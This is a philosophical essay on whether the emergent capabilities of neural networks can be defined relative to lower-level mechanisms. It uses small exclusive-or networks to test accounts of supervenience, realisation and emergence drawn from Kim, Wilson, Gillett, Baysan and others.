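# Whether emergent capabilities of neural networks can be defined relative to lower-level mechanisms

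## What is meant by calling a network's capability emergent?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. Large networks can write stories, solve some mathematics problems and produce computer programs, and people often call such abilities emergent. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress have all discussed "emergent capabilities", often without a clear idea of what the phrase means. Philosophers began using the word "emergent" in the nineteenth century for features of a whole that depend on its parts yet seem new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* still characterizes emergence by dependence and autonomy.

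Emergent capabilities are supposed to depend on lower-level mechanisms and yet be autonomous from them, a combination that is awkward to apply to neural networks. A network's weights and input determine every output by arithmetic, and anyone with enough time can check each step, so the dependence is about as complete as it could be. This makes it unclear what the autonomy would consist of, and whether "emergent" picks out a definite set of capabilities.

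### The parts of a network

The smallest working part is a neuron, or unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, sums the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. One run of the computation from input to output is called a forward pass. The non-linear function is essential because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single layer with different weights.

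Language models also contain attention heads. At each position in a text, a head computes how relevant the other available positions are and combines information from them in those proportions. Researchers who study the inside of networks also refer to features, which are patterns of activation that correlate with some property of the input, and circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that do one job together. Any of these can be called a "component", provided its level of description is stated.

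The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The procedure compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats these steps many times. Programmers choose the network's layout and the training procedure, but nobody hand-codes the facts and skills that the trained model ends up with.

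### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose value is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Jurafsky and Martin, following an earlier textbook, give a network that computes it with two hidden units, that is, units between the input and the output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Their version also applies ReLU to the output, which doesn't change any of the four values. The output counts as 1 when y exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

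| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Output read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both inputs are on and h1 reaches 2, but h2 now switches on too, and its weight of −2 brings the total to 0.

Neither hidden unit can do this alone. If we read them with the same threshold of 0.5, h1 gives "or", which is 1 when at least one input is 1, and h2 gives "and". Changing the weights of a lone unit would not help, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 for a simple kind of unit. Suppose that w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b exceeds some threshold t for exactly the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Then w2 + b and w1 + b are both above t, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is above 2t. But the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are b and w1 + w2 + b, must not exceed t, so their sum, also w1 + w2 + 2b, cannot be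 above 2t. The contradiction remains if the total passes through ReLU first.

h1 equals exactly 1 only in the two cases where the right answer is 1, so a test for that value would recover exclusive-or from h1 alone. No test could recover it from h2 alone, because h2 is 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different right answers. A claim that a component lacks a capability is therefore only as definite as the stated method of reading that component.

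### Having a capability and exercising it

A property is anything true of a thing, such as this network's having two hidden units. A state is the condition a thing is in at a moment, such as having activations of 2 and 1 in the hidden layer. A process goes through a series of states over time, as a forward pass does when it carries the input (1, 1) through those activations to an output of 0. A capability is a kind of property, namely what a trained model can reliably do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions of prompting and use.

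A model can therefore have a capability while it is not running. If the weights of the exclusive-or network are saved on a computer that is switched off, no forward pass takes place, but we would still say that the network has its ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "competence" for having a capability and "performance" for successfully exercising it. It also reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", where the quotation marks signal that a network need not have intentions.

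Accounts of this "would if" form have a known weakness. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) discusses the simplest one, which the philosopher David Lewis stated in 1997: a thing has a disposition to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. If a server erased the weights the instant a query arrived, the network would not answer, even though it could compute exclusive-or until then. If an empty server downloaded the weights the instant a query arrived, it would answer, even though it had no network beforehand that could have the capability. The conditional is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the disposition, as *Extended Intelligence* also concludes. For networks, the sensible repair is to specify in the claim that these weights stay in place, this software runs them, and this rule turns the final numbers into an answer.

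"Reliably" also needs a numerical threshold, because language models usually generate words partly at random. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when the model's probability of success is at least δ, a set margin above zero meant to exclude lucky guesses. This works only where a correct answer is hard to guess. On exclusive-or, a coin toss is right half the time on every input, which clears any small margin. A task with two possible answers therefore needs a threshold above one half.

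### Levels and supervenience

The idea of higher and lower levels comes from a layered picture of nature. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes this picture as common ground among the British philosophers who first developed theories of emergence. Physics is at the bottom, with chemistry, biology and psychology above it, and the objects in each layer are made of objects from the layer below. One can divide a network into similar levels, with weights at the bottom, then units, then heads and circuits, and the whole model at the top. Capabilities such as exclusive-or belong to the whole model. The base is the set of lower-level properties and mechanisms that someone has in mind when calling a capability emergent, and there is usually more than one candidate.

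Dependence between levels is usually called supervenience, which means that there is no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower one. In 1984 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a stricter version, strong supervenience. A family of properties A strongly supervenes on a family B when, necessarily, anything that has a property F from A also has some property G from B, and having G necessitates having F. In the example, F is the capability for exclusive-or and G is the exact wiring and weights. If the threshold for reading the output stays fixed, any network with G has F, but a network can have F without G. For example, if the output weight changes from −2 to −2.1, y for the input (1, 1) becomes −0.1, which still counts as 0, so the network still has the capability.

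Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who calls himself a reductionist, argues in his notebook *Emergent Properties* (2025) that supervenience just means the higher-level property is a function of the lower-level one, which is all a reductionist ever asked for. This seems right as a claim about which facts go with which, but philosophers who use the term also care how strong "necessarily" is meant to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts on which emergence is compatible with physicalism usually require that the base could not possibly occur without the higher property, while accounts of a more radical emergence require only that the laws of nature tie the two together. On either reading, supervenience captures the higher property's dependence on the base but not its autonomy. Every capability of a network, including the unremarkable ones, supervenes on its weights and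 conditions of use.

### Two uses of the word

So far "emergent" has stood for a relation between one whole and its own parts. This use has a long history in neural network research. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) cites the physicist John Hopfield's claim that useful computational properties can emerge as collective properties of a large number of simple, equivalent neurons. But the same paper also describes emergent abilities as ones that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from small models, which is a claim about several networks of different sizes.

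In writing about language models, "emergent" now usually refers to a comparison across model sizes. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, trace this sense to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that most of the roughly 100 papers in a later survey equate emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously as models or their training data grow. Krakauer and colleagues object that the scientific notion concerns parts and wholes and doesn't require abrupt change.

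The two uses can overlap. A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or but three units can, so the ability is absent at one size and present at a larger one. But someone who knew only this would not know how the three units do it, or whether their joint behaviour is anything more than what each contributes. An ability could also improve smoothly and predictably as models grow, and still be one that no single component has. Evidence that an ability appeared suddenly, or that the jump was an artefact of measurement, therefore does not settle the part-whole question.

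Other authors call an ability emergent if nobody designed it. CSET writes that every ability a neural network attains is emergent, because people design only its simple structure and its training algorithm. Under this definition, whether an ability is emergent depends on the network's history. Jurafsky and Martin specify the weights of the exclusive-or network directly, but training could in principle produce the same weights. Only the trained network's ability would then be emergent, though no test of the two networks could tell them apart.

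### Resultant and emergent

The part-whole use began with a contrast between effects that are sums and effects that are not. In 1843 John Stuart Mill distinguished causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, as when two forces act on one body, from causes that combine as chemicals do. An acid and a base yield salt and water, which are not the sum of the acid's effect and the base's. In 1875 G. H. Lewes introduced the word "emergent" for effects of the chemical kind and called the additive ones "resultant". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* gives weight as an example of a resultant, since an object weighs as much as its parts together. In 1925 C. D. Broad defined emergence in terms of deduction instead of addition. He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it "even in theory" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or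 in other wholes. He still held that the parts and their arrangement "completely determined" it.

Whether the exclusive-or network produces an emergent effect depends on which test we apply and, in Mill's test, on what we treat as the causes. If the causes are the two inputs, the effect is emergent by Mill's test, because turning on x1 or x2 alone raises y from 0 to 1, but turning on both leaves y at 0, where a sum would give 2. If the causes are the two hidden units, the effect is resultant, because y is exactly the sum of their contributions, which are 2 and −2 in the last row of the table. By Broad's test the effect is not emergent, because we can deduce all four outputs from the behaviour of the units, their connections and ordinary arithmetic.

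Even that verdict assumes that the base includes the connections. Shalizi points out that if only the properties of the separate parts count, the pressure of a gas is emergent, which need not trouble a reductionist. If the relations among the parts count as well, an emergent property would be a serious matter, but he knows of no good candidate. In the network, if h1 and h2 stay the same but y becomes h1 + 2·h2, the four values become 0, 1, 1 and 4, and the network computes "or". So the hidden units alone do not determine which capability the network has.

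### Two questions

Whether one can define a network's emergent capabilities relative to lower-level mechanisms is two questions. The first is whether one can define "emergent" as a relation between a capability and a stated base, in a way that distinguishes capabilities that are emergent relative to that base from those that are not. The second is whether one can define the capability itself in terms of that base, for example as a property of the network's weights and activations.

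Defining "emergent" relative to lower-level mechanisms does not define the capability itself in those terms. Suppose a capability is emergent relative to a set of components when the whole network has it and none of the components does. This relation is well defined, and it holds for the exclusive-or network relative to h1 and h2, with the threshold of 0.5 throughout. But exclusive-or is defined by inputs and outputs, without any mention of weights. The formula h1 − 2·h2 does not define the capability, because the network with −2.1 in place of −2 also has it.

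Cellular automata are grids of cells that change step by step under fixed local rules, and they produce large moving patterns that few people would have foreseen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such patterns as emergent in a weak sense because they are unexpected, and notes that they can in principle be deduced from the rules and the starting state. Someone could define such a pattern cell by cell, but whether it was unexpected depends on what the observer already knew, which no description of the cells contains.

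## What does it take for components to realise a capability?

A lower-level property realises a higher-level one when it brings the higher-level one about and the higher-level one is nothing over and above it. Philosophers of mind began using the word in the 1960s, mostly by analogy with computers, but for a long time hardly anyone defined it. According to Endicott's *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization*, most philosophers regard Hilary Putnam's early use of "realization" as a placeholder for a relation not yet specified. Later writers have defined the relation in at least three ways, which differ on what counts as the realiser in the exclusive-or network.

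### Playing a role

In 1967 Putnam argued that if creatures with quite different bodies can be in pain, then pain cannot be identical with any one physical property, such as the stimulation of nerve cells called C-fibres. Being in pain would then be more like being a vending machine, which depends on what a thing does and not on what it is made of. Umut Baysan states the corresponding account of realisation in *Emergence, Function, and Realization*. A property P functionally realises a property F if and only if, for some causal role R, having R is what makes F the property it is, and P plays R. For example, being a heart is a matter of pumping blood around an organism, so the physical properties that enable a piece of muscle to do this realise its being a heart. Andrew Melnyk defended a similar account in 2003.

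The role for exclusive-or is to make each of the four inputs lead to an output that counts as the right answer. Neither hidden unit has properties that play this role, because with the usual threshold of 0.5 one unit computes "or" and the other "and". The weights don't play it either if we think of them as a list of numbers in a file, since a file has no outputs. A structural property of the whole network does play it, namely having these units, with these weights, connected in this way and running on suitable software.

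Some properties of a network have no causal role of this kind. Yates (2016), in *Demystifying emergence*, gives the example of being a sphere. A body is a sphere if its surface satisfies a certain equation, whatever effects the body has. Having equal weights on both inputs is a similar property of a hidden unit. Yates therefore broadens the account, so that the properties of a thing or its parts realise a further property whenever the thing meets that property's definition in virtue of them. The capability to compute exclusive-or still has a causal definition, because it is the power to produce outputs that match the truth table, even though the table itself is a piece of mathematics.

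### Two networks with one capability

Both hidden units in the network discussed so far work on x1 + x2, so we can call it the sum network. A second network, the difference network, works on x1 − x2 instead:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

In the difference network, one hidden unit is active only for (1, 0) and the other only for (0, 1), and the output unit adds them. Neither hidden unit is active when both inputs are on, so the output unit doesn't need to subtract a correction as it does in the sum network.

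| x1 | x2 | y in the sum network | y in the difference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks agree exactly on the four inputs that define exclusive-or. This is an example of multiple realisability, the possibility that different lower-level properties realise one higher-level property. By Putnam's argument, the capability can't be identical with having the sum network's weights, because the difference network has the capability without having those weights. Baysan notes that some functionalists identify a property with whatever plays its role. They would have to say that "the capability for exclusive-or" refers to different properties in the two networks.

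It is less clear how different two weight settings must be before they count as two realisations. In the sum network, any output weight on h2 of −1.5 or lower gives the right answers, so infinitely many settings work even if nothing else changes. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because they are alike in the properties that make them suitable for removing corks. By this standard, changing that weight from −2 to −2.1 does not produce a new realisation, but switching to the difference network plausibly does, because the hidden units now compute different things. Yates finds the standard too restrictive, because the two metals ultimately make the corkscrews rigid in different ways. For networks, it is sensible to state the level of description, since there are infinitely many realisers at the level of exact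 weights and far fewer at the level of methods.

### Inheriting causal powers

Other accounts compare the causal powers of the two properties, or what each enables its bearer to bring about. In 1992 Jaegwon Kim proposed that if a system has a mental property on some occasion in virtue of a physical one, then the causal powers of that instance of the mental property are identical with those of the physical property. This is his causal inheritance principle. He used it against physicalists who deny that mental properties are identical with physical ones, since a mental property with exactly the powers of its base seems to cause nothing that the base doesn't already cause.

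Jessica Wilson, Lenny Clapp and Sydney Shoemaker kept the inheritance claim but dropped the identity claim. On their view, which *The Subset View of Realization* states in terms of sets, a physical property realises a mental one when the mental property's causal powers are a non-empty subset of the physical property's powers, so the realiser can have extra powers. The sum network's structure confers the four powers that define exclusive-or, and also the power to output 1 when both inputs are 0.5. The difference network's structure confers the same four powers, but its extra power is to output 0 when both inputs are 0.5. The capability has only the four powers that the structures share, so both structures can realise it.

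A property can have all the powers of another property without realising it. The property of being red and spherical, for example, has all the powers of being red but does not realise being red. Shoemaker simply excludes such conjunctions. Baysan suggests a more general requirement, that a realiser be more fundamental than what it realises. This would exclude such conjunctions because a conjunction is normally less fundamental than its conjuncts.

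Shoemaker long held that one could accept the account without accepting his theory that a property has the same causal profile wherever it could occur, but in *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* he calls that view a mistake. Accepting the theory is harmless for capabilities, because a network that gave the wrong outputs under other laws of nature would not have the capability under those laws.

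Most defenders of the subset account recommend it for its benefits, such as leaving mental properties with some causal work to do. Baysan (2016), in *An argument for power inheritance*, instead tries to derive inheritance from more basic principles. His later statement of the argument has two:

(A) C is a causal power of a property P exactly when the laws of nature guarantee that everything with P has C.

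(B) If P realises Q, then, as a matter of natural law at least, everything that has P has Q.

Let Q be the exclusive-or capability, P the sum network's structure, and C the power to turn the input (1, 1) into an output that counts as 0. C is a power of Q, so by (A) everything that has Q has C. By (B), everything that has P has Q, and therefore has C. So by (A) again, C is a power of P. The same argument applies to any other power of Q, so every causal power of Q is also a power of P.

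(B) is fairly safe to accept if the realiser is specified carefully. C-fibre stimulation in a Petri dish would not be pain, so the realiser has to include background conditions, such as a working nervous system. For a neural network, these conditions are the software that runs it and the rule for reading its output.

The argument depends mainly on (A), as Baysan admits. He accepts it because properties don't literally do anything. It is the knife that cuts bread, not the property of being knife-shaped, so we should work out a property's powers from the powers of the things that have it. The link between having the property and having the power must hold by law, not just in fact. If someone destroyed every yellow thing except one mustard bottle, everything yellow could squirt mustard, but squirting mustard would not be a power of yellowness.

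Even so, (A) seems too broad. Under (A), P has any power that all bearers of P must have, even if they have it because of some other property that always accompanies P. Baysan sees part of this problem and restricts the principle to properties that have some causal powers. He also notes that the argument appears to apply whenever laws of nature tie a property to a base in the same object, whether or not the base realises it. Someone could therefore accept (B) and the argument's logic but still reject inheritance by rejecting (A).

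Peter Menzies and Christian List reject it because they think a cause must make a difference to its effect. Replacing −2 with −2.1 would leave the sum network's answer to (1, 1) unchanged, so on their view the exact weights don't seem to be the cause of that answer. Baysan replies that they conflate which property is the cause with which properties confer the power. The weights and the capability could both confer the power even if only the capability is specific enough to be the cause.

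Paul Noordhof objects that a realised property can have different powers in different realisers. Pain in a robot might cause different behaviour from pain in a human, so pain would have more powers than any one of its realisers. The last row of the table shows a similar case, where a network that computes exclusive-or outputs either 1 or 0 for (0.5, 0.5), depending on which of the two ways it is built. Defenders of inheritance reply that these extra powers belong to the realisers, not to the realised property. This is clearly right for exclusive-or, which is defined only for inputs of 0 and 1. It is less convincing for pain, because there is no agreed list of the powers that define it.

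Derk Pereboom thinks that the powers of a realiser constitute the powers of what it realises, as clay constitutes a statue. Constitution is not identity, so the realised property's powers would not be among the realiser's. Baysan answers that Pereboom describes how powers realise other powers, which is a different relation from the one between properties. He adds that Pereboom assumes constitution from the outset and so has not given an argument against inheritance. This seems fair, but it only shows that the two sides start from different assumptions. Other critics have attacked the principle within the debate about mental causation. Hannikainen (2010) concludes in *Questioning the causal inheritance principle* that inheritance has stricter requirements than the usual formulations imply, and that physicalism may leave mental properties with no effects.

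### Can the parts do the realising?

Carl Gillett objects with the example of a diamond. A diamond can cut glass because it is hard, and it is hard because of how its carbon atoms bond and line up. But no carbon atom can cut glass, since atoms are far too small. If the atoms' properties and relations realise the diamond's hardness, then hardness has a power that its realisers lack, so it cannot have inherited that power from them.

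The usual reply is that inheritance concerns two properties of the same object. The diamond itself has a lattice structure, and that structure gives it the power to cut glass. Gillett anticipated this reply and thinks it misses what scientists are interested in. *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization* (Gillett 2010) argues that the subset account fails to describe the "making-up" relations in mechanistic explanations, where parts and their activities explain a whole.

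Gillett's own account, which he calls dimensioned, allows properties of the parts to be realisers. Properties or relations G1 to Gn realise an instance of a property F in an individual if and only if the individual has the powers that define F in virtue of the powers that G1 to Gn contribute to it or its constituents, and not the other way round. In the sum network, the settings of the hidden units let them pass on activations that the output weights combine into the right answers. Neither hidden unit has the capability, but the network has it in virtue of what they contribute, so the properties of the parts realise it on Gillett's account. They do not realise it on the subset account, because a realiser must have all of the capability's powers, and only the whole network's structure does.

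The base must include the relations among the parts. In the version of part-whole realisation that Endicott gives in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, the properties of the parts must necessitate the property of the whole. The internal settings of each unit are not enough to meet this condition, because three units could have those settings but sit unconnected in a computer's memory and compute nothing. So the properties of the output unit must include "being connected to h2 with a weight of −2".

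Polger and Shapiro, in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, argue that Gillett's diamond example begs the question. Anyone who thinks a realiser must have the powers of what it realises will deny that the atoms' properties realise the diamond's hardness, so the example cannot count against that view. Polger and Shapiro also object that Gillett defines realisation for instances of properties, such as this diamond's hardness. Some realised things are supposed to be multiply realisable, but an instance occurs only once and so cannot occur in several ways. This seems easy to fix by saying that a capability is multiply realisable when different instances of it have different realisers, as the instances in the sum and difference networks do.

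Another of their complaints is harder to answer. Grains of sand make up a pile, molecules contribute to the temperature of a gas, and a lever and screw make up a corkscrew. Gillett calls all of these realisation, although the parts determine the whole in quite different ways, and the phrase "in virtue of" does not distinguish between them. Endicott makes a similar objection, and finds that Gillett's later definition, which mentions mechanisms, still depends on undefined terms. He would require that the parts and their properties explain how the whole gets its property. The exclusive-or network meets this requirement because the arithmetic shows what each unit contributes. For a large model, it would not be enough to know that the weights determine its capabilities.

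The two approaches may be compatible. Endicott combines them by treating realisation as a three-place relation, in which a structural property of a system realises its functional property in virtue of the properties of its parts. In one of his examples, a computer's structure of electronic logic gates realises its processing of an argument involving "or". The structure belongs to the whole computer, but the computer has it because of what the individual circuits do. The exclusive-or network fits the same pattern, since its overall structure plays the role, and the settings and connections of its units explain how.

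This seems the best way to talk about networks, since it lets us say both which thing has the capability and why. It also means that the claim "these components realise that capability" is ambiguous. The claim is true of the hidden units if it means that they and their connections explain the capability, but false if it means that their properties have the capability's causal powers.

### What kind of property is a capability?

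All of this assumes that we can specify the causal role. We can do that with a list when there are only four possible inputs, but nobody can list every input on which a language model should add correctly or translate well. The natural suggestion is to treat a capability as a disposition to respond correctly to inputs of a certain kind. *Capabilities* (2024) distinguishes dispositions from social roles, such as the authority to give orders. A disposition has its basis inside its bearer, so someone who has learned to program in C++ could lose the capability only through a material change in her brain, whereas an officer can lose authority without any change in himself.

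In *The Material Mind*, Kistler treats cognitive abilities as macroscopic dispositions, which belong to a whole system. A simpler example is a haemoglobin molecule's ability to bind and release oxygen, which none of its atoms has. Kistler argues that the parts do not cause such properties, because a cause and its effect must occupy different regions of space and time. A metal's conductivity, for instance, exists at the same time as the underlying behaviour of its electrons. Similarly, training causes a network to acquire a capability, but once training has ended, the weights determine the capability without causing it.

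A system can have a record of successes without having a disposition to succeed. *Extended Intelligence* describes a "Hater of Styrofoam", who destroys a styrofoam glass whenever somebody strikes it, so the glass breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give similar cases for language models. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

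Harding and Sharadin's analysis is meant to exclude such cases. Someone must first fix what counts as a query and what counts as success. The model then has the capability if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, it succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin say the model is "trying" when its output is best explained this way, and they propose a behavioural test for it. The output should change after a relevant change to the input, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same after an irrelevant one, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. A model that obeys the instruction to answer 57 fails the first part of this test.

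The same idea explains why a good benchmark score can mislead. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another largely because it behaved as if it followed three simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. BERT did worse on examples the researchers built so that these rules would give wrong answers.

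If we read the definition's "if" in the ordinary logical way, a model that never attempts a task trivially satisfies the condition and so counts as having the capability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries, but the definition itself should require a minimum number of attempts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more recent definition that doesn't mention trying. It counts a capability as present when a model's average score is significantly above a baseline and remains so under minor changes to the query and prompt. A model no longer qualifies just by never attempting the task, but the definition gives no explicit way to tell whether a model succeeds by doing the task or by doing something else.

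It also matters where the model ends and its background conditions begin. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the procedure that turns its final numbers into text as a background condition. Testing whether h1 equals 1 recovers exclusive-or, so if the method of reading h1 is also a background condition, h1 succeeds under some conditions and, oddly, has the capability on its own. Harding and Sharadin suggest a way to avoid this result, which is to count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. If the threshold of 0.5 always stays fixed, it belongs to the system under test, and h1 lacks the capability.

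The boundary also matters when a company adds a filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together cannot produce such outputs, but the filter only masks the model's own general capability. Similarly, *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. Steering usually alters a model's activations while it runs, so a capability that needs steering belongs to the original model only if we count the alteration as a condition of use rather than a change to the model.

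Defining a capability as a disposition does not specify how components must realise it. The sum network, the difference network and a stored table of the four answers all have the disposition that exclusive-or requires. The table qualifies even though it only stores the answers, because Harding and Sharadin allow that someone who had memorised every possible case would have the ability, and exclusive-or has only four cases. Their framework also permits success conditions on a model's internal states. If we required the system to calculate x1 + x2 as an intermediate step, the sum network would still qualify, but the difference network and the table would not.

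## Can emergence and realisation be defined as complements?

When a base realises a property, the property is nothing over and above the base. When people call a property emergent, they usually mean that it is something more. One could therefore try to define emergence by subtraction: take every higher-level property that depends on a stated base B, remove the ones that B realises, and call the rest emergent. Put exactly, the complement definition is this:

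> A higher-level property Q that depends on B is emergent relative to B if and only if nothing in B realises Q.

Defining emergence as the complement of realisation would be convenient, because any account of realisation would also provide an account of emergence, and every capability of a network would be either realised or emergent, but not both. Jaegwon Kim and Jessica Wilson come closest to proposing this definition, though neither defines emergence in exactly this way.

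### Kim's functional reduction

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, says that a system's total microstructural property consists of its basic particles, their intrinsic properties and the relations that hold them together. He expects emergentists to agree that all the system's other properties supervene on this one. The emergent properties are those that nobody could predict or explain from knowledge of the microstructure. They can still be predicted inductively, since someone who has often seen a property E appear with a structure M can predict E the next time M occurs. Emergentists deny that emergent properties can be predicted theoretically, from M and the laws of its parts alone.

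On Kim's account, theoretical prediction is possible when we can reduce the property in three steps. His example is the gene.

1. Define the property by its causal work. To have E is to have some property P in the base such that certain conditions cause P and P causes certain effects. A gene, for instance, is whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring.
2. Find the properties in the base that do this work. These are the realisers, and for the gene the realiser is DNA.
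3. Find a theory, in terms of the base alone, that explains how the realisers do it.

The same steps work for exclusive-or. The sum network's structure plays the role that defines the capability, and ordinary arithmetic explains how.

The first step distinguishes a reduction from a mere correlation. Kim's *Emergence: Core Ideas and Issues* (2006) compares two ways to infer that Jones is in pain. One starts from the premises that Jones's C-fibres are firing and that anyone whose C-fibres fire is in pain. But the second premise is a law that links the two levels, and the emergentist wants to know why that law holds. The other defines "pain" as a state that tissue damage causes and that leads to avoidance. Facts about the causes and effects of C-fibre firing are then enough to show that Jones is in pain, and the definition itself adds no further fact about the world.

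In 1999 Kim identified emergent properties with those that supervene on a base but cannot be functionally reduced. This is nearly the complement definition, because the second step of functional reduction is to find realisers. The two definitions differ for properties that have no causal definition, such as being a sphere. Kim's first step fails for this property, although Yates would say that the arrangement of a sphere's parts realises its shape. Kim avoids calling the shape emergent only because he already counts microstructural properties of large objects as physical.

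By 2006 Kim thought supervenience and irreducibility were necessary for emergence but not sufficient, because neither is very informative. Supervenience can hold for different reasons. Philosophers who think "good" means something like "pleasant" and philosophers who think we intuit goodness by a special moral sense can agree that moral properties supervene on natural ones. Irreducibility is even less informative. Number theory is irreducible to hydrodynamics, and geological properties are irreducible to economic ones, but these pairs have nothing interesting in common.

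This is a fair complaint if we want to know what emergence is. It matters less if we only want to sort properties, since a negative definition can do that. Zoologists, for example, have no trouble applying "invertebrate", a negative term that covers both squid and beetles.

### Wilson's two schemas

Wilson develops her definitions in response to a problem about causation that she takes from Kim. Suppose that thirst causes someone to reach for a glass of water. The thirst depends on a brain state, and if every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, this brain state already seems to cause the reaching. Either the thirst does nothing, or the reaching has two separate sufficient causes, as when two rocks hit a window at once and each would have broken it alone.

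Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, finds two ways to hold that the thirst is real, distinct from the brain state and effective. One is to deny that physical effects always have sufficient physical causes, so that the thirst can have a power that the brain state lacks. The other is to say that the reaching does have two causes but that this is harmless, because the power that the thirst exercises is one of the brain state's own powers. Each answer yields a schema for a particular instance S of a higher-level feature and a particular instance P of a lower-level one:

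- S is strongly emergent from P when S materially depends on P at the time and has at least one power that P does not have.
- S is weakly emergent from P when S materially depends on P at the time and has some, but not all, of P's powers and no others.

Wilson argues that having fewer powers can make something autonomous because the smaller set can pick out what made the difference. For example, if a different brain state had realised the thirst, the person would still have reached for the water.

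Wilson argues that there are no other ways to be both dependent and causally autonomous. This does not mean that every dependent property is either weakly or strongly emergent. If we compare the powers of S with those of P, there are exactly four possibilities.

| Powers of S | Status on Wilson's account |
|---|---|
| None | Not emergent, because it has no effects |
| All of P's powers and no others | Not emergent, because it has no causal autonomy |
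| Some but not all of P's powers, and no others | Weakly emergent |
| At least one power that P lacks | Strongly emergent |

So Wilson's account cleanly divides weak from strong emergence, not emergent from realised properties. Baysan points out that what Wilson calls weak emergence is what he calls realisation. In Wilson's vocabulary, realised properties are one kind of emergent property, and the complement definition could at most define strong emergence. Even then it would fit imperfectly, because a dependent property with no powers is not realised on the subset account, which requires at least one shared power. Such a property would therefore be emergent under the complement definition but not under Wilson's strong schema.

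Gozzano (2024), in *The Emerging Limits of Emergentism*, objects to the weak schema. He argues that mental features are systematically related to one another and to stimuli. If a stimulus doubles in strength, for example, the sensation changes by some regular amount. The states that realise the sensations must then show a matching pattern. But in many of the cases that interest its defenders, weak emergence requires that it not matter how the feature is realised. Gozzano concludes that systematic features probably can't be weakly emergent, although he grants that his argument is not decisive.

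The objection seems to prove too much. Addition is highly systematic, since the answer to 24 + 34 must be one more than the answer to 23 + 34, yet brass gears and electronic circuits can both add. Systematic relations limit what can be a realiser by requiring the right pattern of inputs and outputs, but very different mechanisms can share that pattern. Gozzano anticipates a reply of this sort. He says that an iron lever and a wooden one may do the same job in a machine but respond differently to fire, and we can't tell in advance that fire will never matter. This is true of levers, but the definition of the exclusive-or capability settles in advance which inputs matter. And if Gozzano were right, the feature would be closer to its realiser than Wilson thinks, which would make it a worse candidate for strong emergence.

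### Four contrasts

Baysan contrasts realisation with strong emergence in four ways, each giving one necessary condition for realisation and one for strong emergence. P is the lower-level property and Q the higher-level one.

| Contrast | P realises Q only if | Q is emergent from P only if |
|---|---|---|
| Over-and-aboveness | Q is nothing over and above P | Q is over and above P |
| Fundamentality | P is more fundamental than Q | Q is at least as fundamental as P |
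| Necessitation | P metaphysically necessitates Q | P necessitates Q by the laws of nature, but not metaphysically |
| Causal powers | every causal power of Q is also a power of P | Q has some causal power that P lacks |

Baysan admits that "over and above" is something of a metaphor. He explains it by saying that one can think a whole is nothing over and above its parts without thinking it is identical with them. This thought suggested the complement definition, so it cannot settle disputed cases. "Over and above" has to get its content from the other three contrasts.

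The contrast in fundamentality requires an emergent property to be dependent and yet no less fundamental than what it depends on. Some philosophers hold such views, although they sound contradictory. They think, for example, that a person depends on the parts of a body and is still fundamental. No property can satisfy both conditions in this row, but a property could satisfy neither if there were no common scale on which to rank it against P.

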